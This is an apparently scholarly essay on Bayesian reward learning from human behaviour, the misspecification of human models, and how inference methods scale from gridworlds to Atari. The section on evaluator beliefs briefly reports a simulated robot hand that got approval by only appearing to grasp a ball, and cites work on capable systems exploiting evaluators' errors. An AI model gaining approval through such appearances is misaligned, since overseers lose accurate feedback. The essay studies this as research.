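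In another example, the agent takes the long route to the café, and the noodle shop on the way is closed. The agent may have been avoiding the donut store, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The posterior keeps both explanations and links the unknowns correctly, so how much the agent values noodles affects the fit only if the agent believed the shop was open.

The contrast is clearest in three walks by one agent, which eats at the donut store twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vague. More accurate inference would not have changed the second model's conclusion, because the error comes from its assumptions.

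Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people about the same three walks, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. They present this as agreement with the model, but the evidence is weak. With 50 people, a share of 54% has a standard error of seven percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The paper gives ±7 as a 95% interval, which looks half as wide as it should be. The share of people who hold an opinion is also a different quantity from the probability that one observer assigns to it.

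The other experiments by Evans and colleagues are more convincing. When 120 people rated possible explanations for the first two routes, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. When 71 others wrote their own explanations, without knowing whether the agent was well informed, the three kinds that fitted best under the model were also the three most common. But people judging an agent can all make the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement, which simulated agents with known preferences would provide.

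### Can behaviour separate values from biases?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that observers can't learn the right human model from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any real dataset could provide. The observer must then split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

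The argument starts from the fact that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed actions. An obvious reply is that scientists always have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they prefer simple ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every pair that fits the person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, which sets a minimum length. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by fixed routine. In another, the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. In the third, the person hates whatever they do and always picks the worst option.

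Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but probably not others built to meet the requirement.

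The weakest premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture, is that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. They support it by pointing out that a full account of human biases needs a lot of detail. For example, it must explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, so behaviour alone doesn't settle which ones are.

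The argument can work without this premise, because reversing both the planner and the reward function always gives another pair that fits and is about as simple. In the example with options A and B, suppose the observer gives equal prior probability to a person who follows the Boltzmann rule and one who follows its reverse, choosing the worse option more often. The probability that w is negative is then exactly 50%, however many choices the observer sees.

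Anyone would rightly dismiss the reversed person, but doing so relies on an assumption about people that their choices can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives.

The process behind a choice may provide further evidence. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, in which case she wants the money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, in which case she wants to please him. Seeing how she decided would show which explanation is right, but only if the observer knows what each part of the process represents. Another assumption, raised in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that people can be mistaken in anything they do except when they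 describe how they want their lives to go. That may be a better assumption than most, but it could also be wrong.

The default example also relies on a normative assumption, that accepting the default is a habit unrelated to what the person wants. Some people may accept it because they value not having to decide. Computing a posterior, however accurately, cannot determine whether to treat accepting the default as a habit or as evidence of what the person values.

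### How wrong can the human model be?

Researchers have to choose a human model, so they need to know how close to the truth it must be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for an observer with unlimited data. If the aim is only to find out which behaviour is best for the person, the Boltzmann rule doesn't have to match the exact probabilities of the person's actions. The person only has to take every action sometimes and the best action in each state most often. The person who takes the default fails this condition, because with w = −1 they take the worse option most often.

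If the aim is to rank all possible policies correctly, the Boltzmann rule tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error, even for the easier aim.

The 2022 paper also proves that a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong optimal behaviour, but it suggests that a nearly correct one would presumably give nearly correct results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one on the STARC scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

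Two commuters show how this can happen. Both have a discount factor of 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The first gets a reward of 890 for entering a park and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. Since 0.89 × 1,000 = 890, the rewards cancel, and this commuter acts as if the park made no difference. The second has the same rewards with the signs reversed and behaves identically. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a visit is worth 890 − 900 = −10 to the first commuter and +10 to the second. If ordinary streets are worth about 1, their preferences at that discount factor are nearly opposite. Because the commuters behave identically, the observer infers the same reward function for both, and it must be far from the truth for at least one.

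Skalse and Abate prove the same result for wrong transition probabilities. They also show that a tiny error in the observed choice probabilities can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, someone with w = 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with w = −0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. Mistaking one for the other is the largest possible error under STARC, which ignores the scale of rewards, but acting on the wrong preference would reduce either person's reward by only 0.01.

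These theorems describe worst cases, and a sensible prior would practically rule some of them out. Under the gridworld test's prior, which has a standard deviation of 3, a reward of 890 has effectively zero probability. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true one is still among them. The theorems also concern a single inferred reward function rather than a posterior. One could easily measure how much a slightly wrong discount factor matters for Bayesian inference on a small board by computing one reference posterior with 0.89 and another with 0.9.

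The standard models also assume that people already know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, the behaviour generally reveals only the preferred action in each state, not how the other actions compare. The paper bounds the error in the inferred rewards under stronger assumptions, which make the learner's choices also reflect how good the other actions are.

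### What evaluators believe

People who rate an AI system's behaviour may also misperceive what it did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the learner knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good.

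In their model, the evaluator scores each piece of behaviour by adding up the rewards of the features they believe it has. One of their examples is computer code with four relevant features. Suppose the evaluator's rewards are −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one valid block of code, so they score it 3 instead of −2. The scores of three other blocks, none of which has a vulnerability, are enough to determine the other three rewards. The table shows what a learner that knows the true features of every block concludes about the reward for a vulnerability.

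| Blocks scored | Learner assumes the evaluator sees everything | Learner models what the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Four, with the vulnerability missed | 0 | could be anything |
| The same four, plus one with a vulnerability noticed | −2.5 (best fit) | −5 |

The scores contain no noise and the algebra is exact, so the errors in the middle column come entirely from the human model. With four blocks, the learner in that column infers with certainty that vulnerabilities are harmless. The other learner correctly infers that the scores contain no information about vulnerabilities, and with one more block it finds the true reward.

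This learner needs to know which vulnerabilities the evaluator missed, which is rarely possible in practice. Lang and Forré prove that a less exact belief model can be enough, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the less exact model. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but the paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

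Evaluators' preferences also depend on what they believe a system will be able to do. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), an evaluator may prefer a path that would be best for a perfectly competent agent, even though the trained agent won't be able to follow it well. In the paper's human study, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concludes that if evaluators' errors follow a pattern that the system they train can learn, a sufficiently capable system is guaranteed to generalise in undesirable ways.

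A simpler remedy is to change β for feedback that is likely to be biased, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does. A lower β makes the observer treat a choice as weaker evidence. In the example with the default, β = 0.5 under the Boltzmann rule raises the probability that w is negative from 1.1% to 4.2%. This helps, but no positive β can correct the direction of the error. If someone who prefers B keeps choosing A most of the time, the observer eventually becomes certain that they prefer A.

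Sometimes it is the learner that can't observe the full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) replaces raw observations with estimated probabilities of the hidden state. The paper derives a bound on the final reward error that accounts for the errors in those estimates and the limited number of comparisons.

### Finding the cause of a failure

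A wrong human model can do more harm than a poor approximation, but researchers still need a way to tell which one caused a particular failure. Suppose a team uses the Boltzmann rule with a Laplace approximation. For a large group of people, this method puts the probability of preferring B at 3.5%, but interviews suggest that the true share is about 14%. The team could work on a better sampler or a better human model. Exact inference under the same rule gives 1.1%, which is even further from 14%, so a better sampler would not help.

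In the gridworld test, by contrast, the reference had nearly the right coverage under the same human model as AVRIL, so improving that model could not have fixed AVRIL's intervals.

Better human models can also make inference harder. When the observer considers both the Boltzmann rule and its reverse, the posterior for w has one peak at 2.13 and another at −2.13. A Laplace approximation centred on the positive peak puts the probability that w is negative at 3.5% instead of 50%. The restaurant scenarios also have several separate explanations. A fast method that works well under the Boltzmann rule may fail once a researcher adds biases, so it needs a new reference solution for each human model.

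Existing studies cover only part of the two-by-two table. Evans and colleagues used exact inference with and without biases in the model, but no fast method. The gridworld test compared fast and near-exact methods under the correct model only. *MAVRL* (2026) tests a variational method under correct and deliberately wrong settings. In one of its tests, the simulated labellers have β = 0.01 but the model uses β = 5. For a reward gap of 1, the labellers pick the better option 50.2% of the time, while the model predicts 99.3%. Adding exact posteriors under both settings would show whether the approximation increases the error caused by the wrong setting or hides some of it.

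The restaurant problem would suit a complete test, because enumeration is practical there:

1. Draw the restaurants' values and the agent's biases and beliefs from the prior, and simulate a few walks for each of several thousand agents.
2. Infer each agent's preferences by enumeration and with the fast method, using the full model and then a model without biases.
3. Record the probability that each of the four combinations gives to the agent preferring the café.
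4. Compare these probabilities with the agents' true preferences, using calibration and a strictly proper score such as the log probability of the truth.

Enumeration under the full model should be well calibrated and have the best average score, apart from sampling noise and grid error. The other three scores would then show how much each error worsens the score, and whether the two errors cancel.

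With real people, nobody knows the right model, so the column for it can't be filled in. Researchers can still compute reference posteriors under several plausible human models and see how much they differ. For the person with the default, the two models differ by 13 percentage points, while the Laplace approximation is off by only 2.4, so researchers should work on the human model first. Changing the data would help more here than any amount of computing. If the observer makes B the default in some of the choices, the person can't pick A by habit in those cases, so each choice of A there is exactly as informative about w as it would be under the plain Boltzmann rule.

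## From small problems to large ones

Developers want to use fast inference methods on problems far too large for a reference solution, so they need to know whether results from small problems will still hold at that size. The table lists the main comparisons with references, from smallest problem to largest.

| Problem | Unknowns | Reference | Cost of the reference | Methods tested | What failed |
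|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, made five times | 1 | Grid of values | Negligible | Laplace | Tail probabilities |
| Gridworlds | 64 | ValueWalk | At most an hour per board (estimate) | QVIRL, AVRIL | AVRIL's widths, QVIRL's tails |
| Membrane | 64 | Random-walk MCMC | 30 CPU-years | None in the original study | Some of the reference's own variances |
| Seismic travel times | 441 | Random-walk MCMC | 480 CPU hours | ADVI, SVGD | ADVI's map of uncertainty |
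| Stirred fluid | About 1,000 | MCMC | 11 days per million samples | 4DVAR, Kalman-type filters | Most variances, some means |
| Image classifier | About 270,000 | HMC | 61 million passes through the data | Ensembles, variational inference, small-batch samplers | Mean-field approximation, and HMC itself on damaged images |

The number of unknowns is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. The gridworld and the membrane both have 64 unknowns, but an independent draw took about 36 seconds for the membrane and would take less than one second for a gridworld. The posterior for the fluid's final state was nearly normal despite having 1,000 unknowns, while the posterior from the five choices was skewed with only one unknown. A result applies to a larger problem only if its cause is also present there.

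### Errors built into a method

The main reason to trust small tests is that some errors follow directly from the form of an approximation, so they occur in problems of any size. A normal distribution has one peak in any number of dimensions, so a Laplace approximation will miss a posterior's second peak whether there are two unknowns or two million. Similarly, a method that treats the unknowns as independent can't represent correlations between them.

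However, such an error can become much worse as the problem grows. Suppose a posterior gives each of n rewards a variance of 1 and every pair a correlation of 0.5. Standard variational inference with independent normal distributions gives each reward a variance between 0.5 and 0.75. The table shows the effect on the total reward of a plan that collects all n rewards, ignoring discounting.

| Rewards | True variance of the total | Variance under the approximation | Standard deviation too small by a factor of |
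|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 55 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 50.5 | 10 |

A test with two rewards would correctly show that the method is overconfident, but not how overconfident it is about a long plan.

Law and Stuart make an unusually strong claim of this kind. They conclude from their simulated fluid that weather filters can estimate the mean well but not the uncertainty, and that this is "intrinsic to the algorithms" and would not change in a more complex model. They attribute this to the filters' use of approximations such as covariances that don't follow the changing flow, linear models and small ensembles. None of these weaknesses depends on having 1,000 unknowns, and a more turbulent flow would worsen the last two.

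Law and Stuart only claim that the conclusions hold when the assumptions behind the filters fail, and an experiment on a small flow can't establish whether those assumptions fail in a particular forecasting system. Frequent, precise observations could keep a large model closer to linear than a small one with few observations. The real-data study they cite in support found that best estimates from the ensemble filter and 4DVAR had smaller errors than those from 3DVAR, but this finding doesn't cover the methods' stated uncertainty. Law and Stuart also call for follow-up studies on models that include more of the instabilities that drive real weather.

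The claim is most convincing for 3DVAR, whose fixed covariance is wrong by design. It is weaker for the ensemble filter, because Law and Stuart's version did not include localisation, which forecasters use. Localisation shrinks the filter's estimated correlations between distant places towards zero, since a small ensemble produces many such correlations by chance. According to *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us about particle filters* (2017), localised filters with 50 to a few hundred members handle hundreds of millions of unknowns, with errors comparable to their stated spread. The small test would have led us to expect worse, though this doesn't prove that the filters' posteriors are right.

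Rankings of methods are even less likely to carry over to larger problems than individual errors are. In the chaotic flow, the Fourier diagonal filter had the least accurate mean of the filters when observations came every 0.02 time units, but the most accurate when they came every 0.5 units and the window was longer, even though the number of unknowns was the same.

### Why particle filters collapse

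The particle filter is the best counterexample to the argument for transfer because it has no built-in error of this kind. With enough particles, it approaches the exact posterior. It would probably rank first in a comparison of filters on a small problem.

The trouble comes from the weights. Take the earlier example in which an instrument measures n independent unknowns, with forecast and noise variances of 1. The filter draws N particles from the forecast and gives particle i a weight proportional to exp(−V_i), where

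V_i = ½ Σ (y_j − x_ij)²

Here y_j is the measurement of unknown j, and x_ij is the particle's value for it. Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, outlines why one particle ends up with nearly all the weight:

1. V is a sum of n independent terms, so for large n it is roughly normal across the particles. Each term has an average variance of 2.5, so the variance of V is τ² = 2.5n.
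2. The heaviest particle is the one with the smallest V. Among N draws from a normal distribution, the smallest is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean, and the average gap to the next smallest is about τ/√(2 ln N).
3. A gap in V becomes a ratio between weights of exp(−gap). With 1,000 particles and 160 unknowns, the average gap is 5.4, and a gap of that size leaves the second particle with 0.5% of the heaviest one's weight.

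Adding up the weights of all the other particles gives an approximation for the largest weight, w_max, when τ is large:

average of 1/w_max ≈ 1 + √(2 ln N) / τ

To keep this average constant as n grows, ln N must grow in proportion to τ², so N must grow exponentially with n. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) proves that if N grows more slowly, the largest weight tends to one. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2008) estimates that an example like this with 200 unknowns needs at least 10¹¹ particles. When Snyder simulated 1,000 particles with 160 unknowns, the largest weight was close to one in over 400 of 1,000 runs.

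The exponent depends on τ², the variance of the log-likelihood, and not directly on the number of unknowns. If r_j is the forecast variance of unknown j divided by its noise variance, then on average

τ² = Σ r_j (1 + 1.5 r_j)

For 200 unknowns with r = 0.1, τ² is 23, about the same as for nine unknowns with r = 1. This is why researchers speak of an effective dimension. In reward inference, the demonstrations largely determine this dimension. The rejection method that Ramachandran and Amir used as a check has the same problem, and a smaller board would not necessarily help.

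Better versions of the filter can postpone the collapse. The "optimal" proposal uses the new observation when it generates the particles. If half of the forecast variance comes from random errors in the model, this reduces τ² by a factor of five. The number of particles needed still grows exponentially, but Snyder expects the method to help in problems with a few tens or hundreds of unknowns.

Tempering introduces the observation gradually. The filter raises the likelihood to a small power, reweights the particles, moves them with a few MCMC steps, and repeats these steps, increasing the power until it reaches 1. In the example with 200 unknowns, using a power of 1/20 for the first step reduces the variance of the log-weights from 500 to 1.25. Pons Llopis, Kantas and colleagues (2018), in *Particle Filtering for Stochastic Navier–Stokes Signal Observed with Linear Additive Noise*, combine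 tempering with better proposals for a randomly disturbed fluid. They designed the method to work with a moderate number of particles and to keep working as the simulation's resolution increases. The collapse therefore affects the basic particle filter but not every method that uses particles.

A researcher can also predict the collapse without building the large filter. *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters* (Slivinski and Snyder, 2016) estimates τ² from an ensemble Kalman filter that is already running, then uses the formula to calculate how many particles the new filter would need. The formula was still useful in tests on Lorenz-96, a simple model often used for testing weather filters, although the model is nonlinear. This method is much better than extrapolating from a success because it estimates the quantity that causes the failure.

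### When to believe a small failure

We generally learn more from a failure on a small problem than from a success. A failure disproves the claim that the method is accurate in general, and if the cause is clear, we can expect the method to fail wherever that cause recurs. A success shows only that one problem didn't expose a weakness. Larger problems usually have more peaks and longer chains of correlation and need more computation, any of which could expose a weakness.

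A method that fails on a small problem may still work on a large one, most obviously when the small problem has much less data. In the seismic tests, the Laplace approximation was much closer to the other methods when the waves carried more detail. A reward learner with 10,000 comparisons and a few dozen well-measured features may have a nearly normal posterior, so a Laplace approximation could be adequate there even if it did badly with five choices.

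The small problem may also lack the structure that a remedy depends on. Localisation relies on distant places being nearly independent, so it suits a planet better than a small box of fluid. Whether reward inference has a similar structure depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, as in the gridworlds, a reward 44 steps away has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so distant parts of a large board hardly affect each other. With γ = 0.99, the weight doesn't fall to 1% until about 460 steps away. A method that works on one part of a board at a time might therefore do well with γ = 0.9 but badly with γ = 0.99.

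### QVIRL from gridworlds to Atari

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested QVIRL on gridworlds, two control tasks and two Atari games, so their study is useful for examining how the evidence changes as problems grow. The control tasks were Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation with an eight-number state and four actions, and Highway, a driving simulation that describes the road with 25 numbers. In the Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, the program receives four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels. The table shows which measures were available at each stage.

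| Measure | Gridworlds | Lunar Lander | Highway | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a reference posterior | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coverage of the true rewards | Yes | No | No | No |
| Returns of cautious policies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Returns of ordinary policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction of the expert's choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing demonstrations | Compared with ValueWalk | Compared with random choice | No | No |

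The measures used only in the gridworlds depend most directly on the width of the reward posterior. They include the performance of cautious policies, where QVIRL had its clearest weakness. The returns reported for the larger problems are much less informative about uncertainty. On Lunar Lander and Highway, QVIRL reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, but every method reached them with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on Highway.

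Choosing demonstrations does use the uncertainty estimates, which makes it a useful test of them. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rejected a variational method because its uncertainty estimates were unreliable for this purpose, and used MCMC instead. On Lunar Lander, QVIRL clearly beat random choice when it picked the starting states for new demonstrations. But a method only needs to rank the candidates well to pass this test, even if all its standard deviations are much too small.

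QVIRL also changes between the gridworlds and the larger tasks. A neural network replaces the table of values, and a single observed next state replaces the exact transition probabilities. On Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusts the prior's spread and smoothness together with the posterior, so a reference has no fixed target to approximate.

The most important change is in the training objective. On a gridworld, the KL term covers every reward, and Bayes' rule fixes its weight. On the larger tasks, the program calculates the term on small batches and multiplies the average per point by a setting λ. If the rewards at M points were independent, with N demonstrated steps in total and B in each batch, the correct value would be λ = BM/N. In a continuous space, nothing determines M. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge this setting as a drawback, but they also list its absence among QVIRL's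 advantages over AVRIL. Only the gridworld version lacks the setting, so good coverage there is weak evidence that the posterior on Lunar Lander has the right width.

The study also offers recent evidence that rankings can persist, since QVIRL predicted the expert's choices better than AVRIL on both Atari games, as its gridworld results would suggest. On Space Invaders, QVIRL's average log-probability was −5.19 and AVRIL's was −18.62. An earlier test by Bajgar and colleagues fits this pattern. With few demonstrations on Lunar Lander, AVRIL averaged about −10, while guessing uniformly among the four actions would score −1.39. AVRIL's overconfidence thus seems to persist on larger problems, as we would expect from a method that keeps only one estimate of the Q-values.

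The ranking by returns was less stable. AVRIL did worse than random movement on the gridworlds and lost badly at Pong, but on Space Invaders it scored 658 against QVIRL's 701, a difference of less than one standard error. The Space Invaders returns alone give no reason to prefer either method. IQ-Learn, which provides no reward posterior, scored 740.

ValueWalk could partly fill the gap on Lunar Lander. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues ran it on that task for 10,000 steps after 4,000 warm-up steps. The version they used samples the parameters of a Q-function and applies the prior only at selected states and actions. It also omits the determinant, which requires as many Q-parameters as rewards. A difference between its results and QVIRL's could therefore come from the methods' different descriptions of the Q-function as well as from QVIRL's approximations. The difference would still be worth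 measuring, especially if both methods used the same fixed prior.

### Refining the problem in steps

Engineers who solve equations on a mesh usually solve them on several, halving the spacing each time, and plot the error against the spacing. If the error falls by a factor of four with each halving, they can estimate how fine a mesh they need. Researchers can plot a similar curve for an inference method, with the number of unknowns on one axis and its distance from the reference solution on the other.

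Bajgar and colleagues timed ValueWalk on boards with 3, 6 and 12 squares per side, and these boards would suit such a study. At the published speeds, 10,000 independent draws would take about half an hour on the smallest board and about two hours on each of the others. Ten boards of each size would therefore take about two days on one machine.

When a researcher refines a gridworld, the problem should stay the same while the squares get smaller. If every square has an independent reward with a standard deviation of 3, halving the side of the squares twice reduces the standard deviation of the average reward over one original square from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.75. The prior should therefore make nearby rewards similar. The discount factor must also change, from 0.9 per step to 0.949 and then 0.974, so that a reward at a given distance keeps its value, and the reward per step should shrink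 with the length of the step. A path will still contain more choices with less at stake in each, so the researcher should also report how much the reference posterior narrows.

Enlarging the board while keeping the squares the same size is a different experiment, and its average error can be misleading. Twenty-five choices can reach every square of a 3 × 3 board but at most 25 of the 144 squares on a 12 × 12 board. On most of the larger board, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the average error could fall as the board grows even if the method got worse on the squares with data. Studies should therefore report errors on visited and unvisited squares separately.

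The choice of distance also matters. Suppose the unknowns are independent, and a method gets their means right but makes every standard deviation 10% too large. The total variation distance between the method's joint distribution and the reference's is 0.05 for one unknown, 0.41 for 64 and 0.97 for 1,000, although the error in each unknown is the same. The 2017 paper on the ensemble Kalman filter describes the same effect in that filter, where the weights collapse if one treats the members as weighted particles, while the average error per unknown stays small. A refinement study should therefore use the error in each unknown, measured in the reference's standard deviations, and the error in a few fixed plans.

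### Changing one difficulty at a time

Moving from an 8 × 8 board to Lunar Lander changes the number of unknowns, the amount of data, the discount factor and the method, so if the results get worse, nobody can tell which change was responsible. It is better to start from one well-understood board, vary the number of squares, choices and peaks one at a time, and then test a few combinations to look for interactions.

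Bajgar and colleagues found that the effect of a wrong β changed with the amount of data. They trained QVIRL with right and wrong values of β on 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, repeating each case with 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the expert's best action better when β was set for a less consistent person than the real expert. A test with a single demonstration would therefore be a poor basis for choosing β.

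A second peak is easy to add to the posterior, and its correct weight is known for a problem of any size. The peak comes from including the reversed person from the discussion of biases, who follows the Boltzmann rule for the opposite of their own rewards. If the prior on rewards is symmetric about zero and the observer thinks the ordinary and the reversed person equally likely, the exact posterior must give each kind of person a probability of 50% and each reward a mean of zero, whatever the demonstrations. This test would work on an 8 × 8 board or an Atari game, and a method that found only one of the peaks would fail it.

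### Exact answers for part of a large problem

Some parts of a large problem have exact answers even when the whole does not. Examples include the last layer of a reward model with frozen features, and a board on which all the rewards but one are known. Bajgar and colleagues used such a board to illustrate QVIRL, with a prior standard deviation of 10 for the unknown square and 0.1 for the others. One demonstration did not show whether the person would cross the unknown square. A plan based on the posterior mean crossed it, because crossing had a Q-value of 8.0 and the first step of the detour had 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the unknown reward, the Q-value for crossing fell to 2.7 and the plan took the detour.

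QVIRL's posterior was compared with ValueWalk's, but a grid of values for the unknown reward would also work if the other rewards were fixed. Each value requires solving the planning problem once, so 200 values take 200 solutions, even on a board with thousands of squares.

However, a method that treats the unknowns as independent can pass this test easily, because there are no correlations to miss when everything else is fixed. In the example with n correlated rewards, such a method gives each reward exactly the variance it would have if all the others were known. The researcher should therefore leave two or three related rewards unknown at once, such as those of neighbouring squares. A grid with 100 values for each of two rewards requires 10,000 planning solutions, which is still practical on a moderately large board.

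### A proposed ladder for reward inference

The following ladder is a new proposal, not an established benchmark. Each rung adds a few difficulties to the one before. The sampling times are for 10,000 independent draws, based on the samplers' published speeds.

| Rung | Problem | Check | Main addition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One to three unknown rewards | Grid of values | Skewed tails | Seconds to hours |
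| 2 | 3 × 3 board | ValueWalk against PolicyWalk with HMC | Several correlated rewards | About 3 hours per board |
| 3 | 8 × 8 board, 5 to 400 choices | ValueWalk | Amount of data | About 2 hours per board and amount of data |
| 4 | 12 × 12 board | ValueWalk, with PolicyWalk on one board | Size | 2 hours per board, plus 51 hours for PolicyWalk |
| 5 | The same 12 × 12 boards, using the method's large-scale version | References from rung 4 | Neural network, small batches, sampled transitions | No new sampling |
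| 6 | Lunar Lander, with rewards drawn from a fixed prior | Simulation-based calibration | Continuous states | One trained expert per reward function |
| 7 | Atari games | Reversed person, held-out choices | Raw images | 1.5 to 7 GPU hours per QVIRL run |

Rung 5 would fill the most important gap in the evidence for QVIRL by separating the effect of changing the method from the effect of changing the problem. It would take very little work once the references exist. If the table version matched the reference and the network version did not, the researcher could adjust λ on these boards and see whether any one value worked for all of them. If the best value varied widely between boards, the researcher would have little reason to trust any particular value on Lunar Lander.

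On rung 6, training QVIRL for 100 reward functions would take at most 25 hours, since each run takes 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Training the experts would probably take longer. An expert that had not learned its task properly would distort the ranks, so the researcher should first check each expert's return.

Before running rung 4, the researcher should predict its errors from those on rungs 2 and 3, keeping the amount of data per square the same on all three. Suppose a method's typical error is 0.10 standard deviations with 9 rewards and 0.16 with 64. A straight line through these points on logarithmic axes predicts about 0.20 with 144. A measured error of 0.21 would support the curve and make a cautious extrapolation to a somewhat larger board reasonable. An error of 0.50 would mean that something new had gone wrong between 64 and 144 rewards, and the researcher should find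 the cause before moving on to problems that have no reference.
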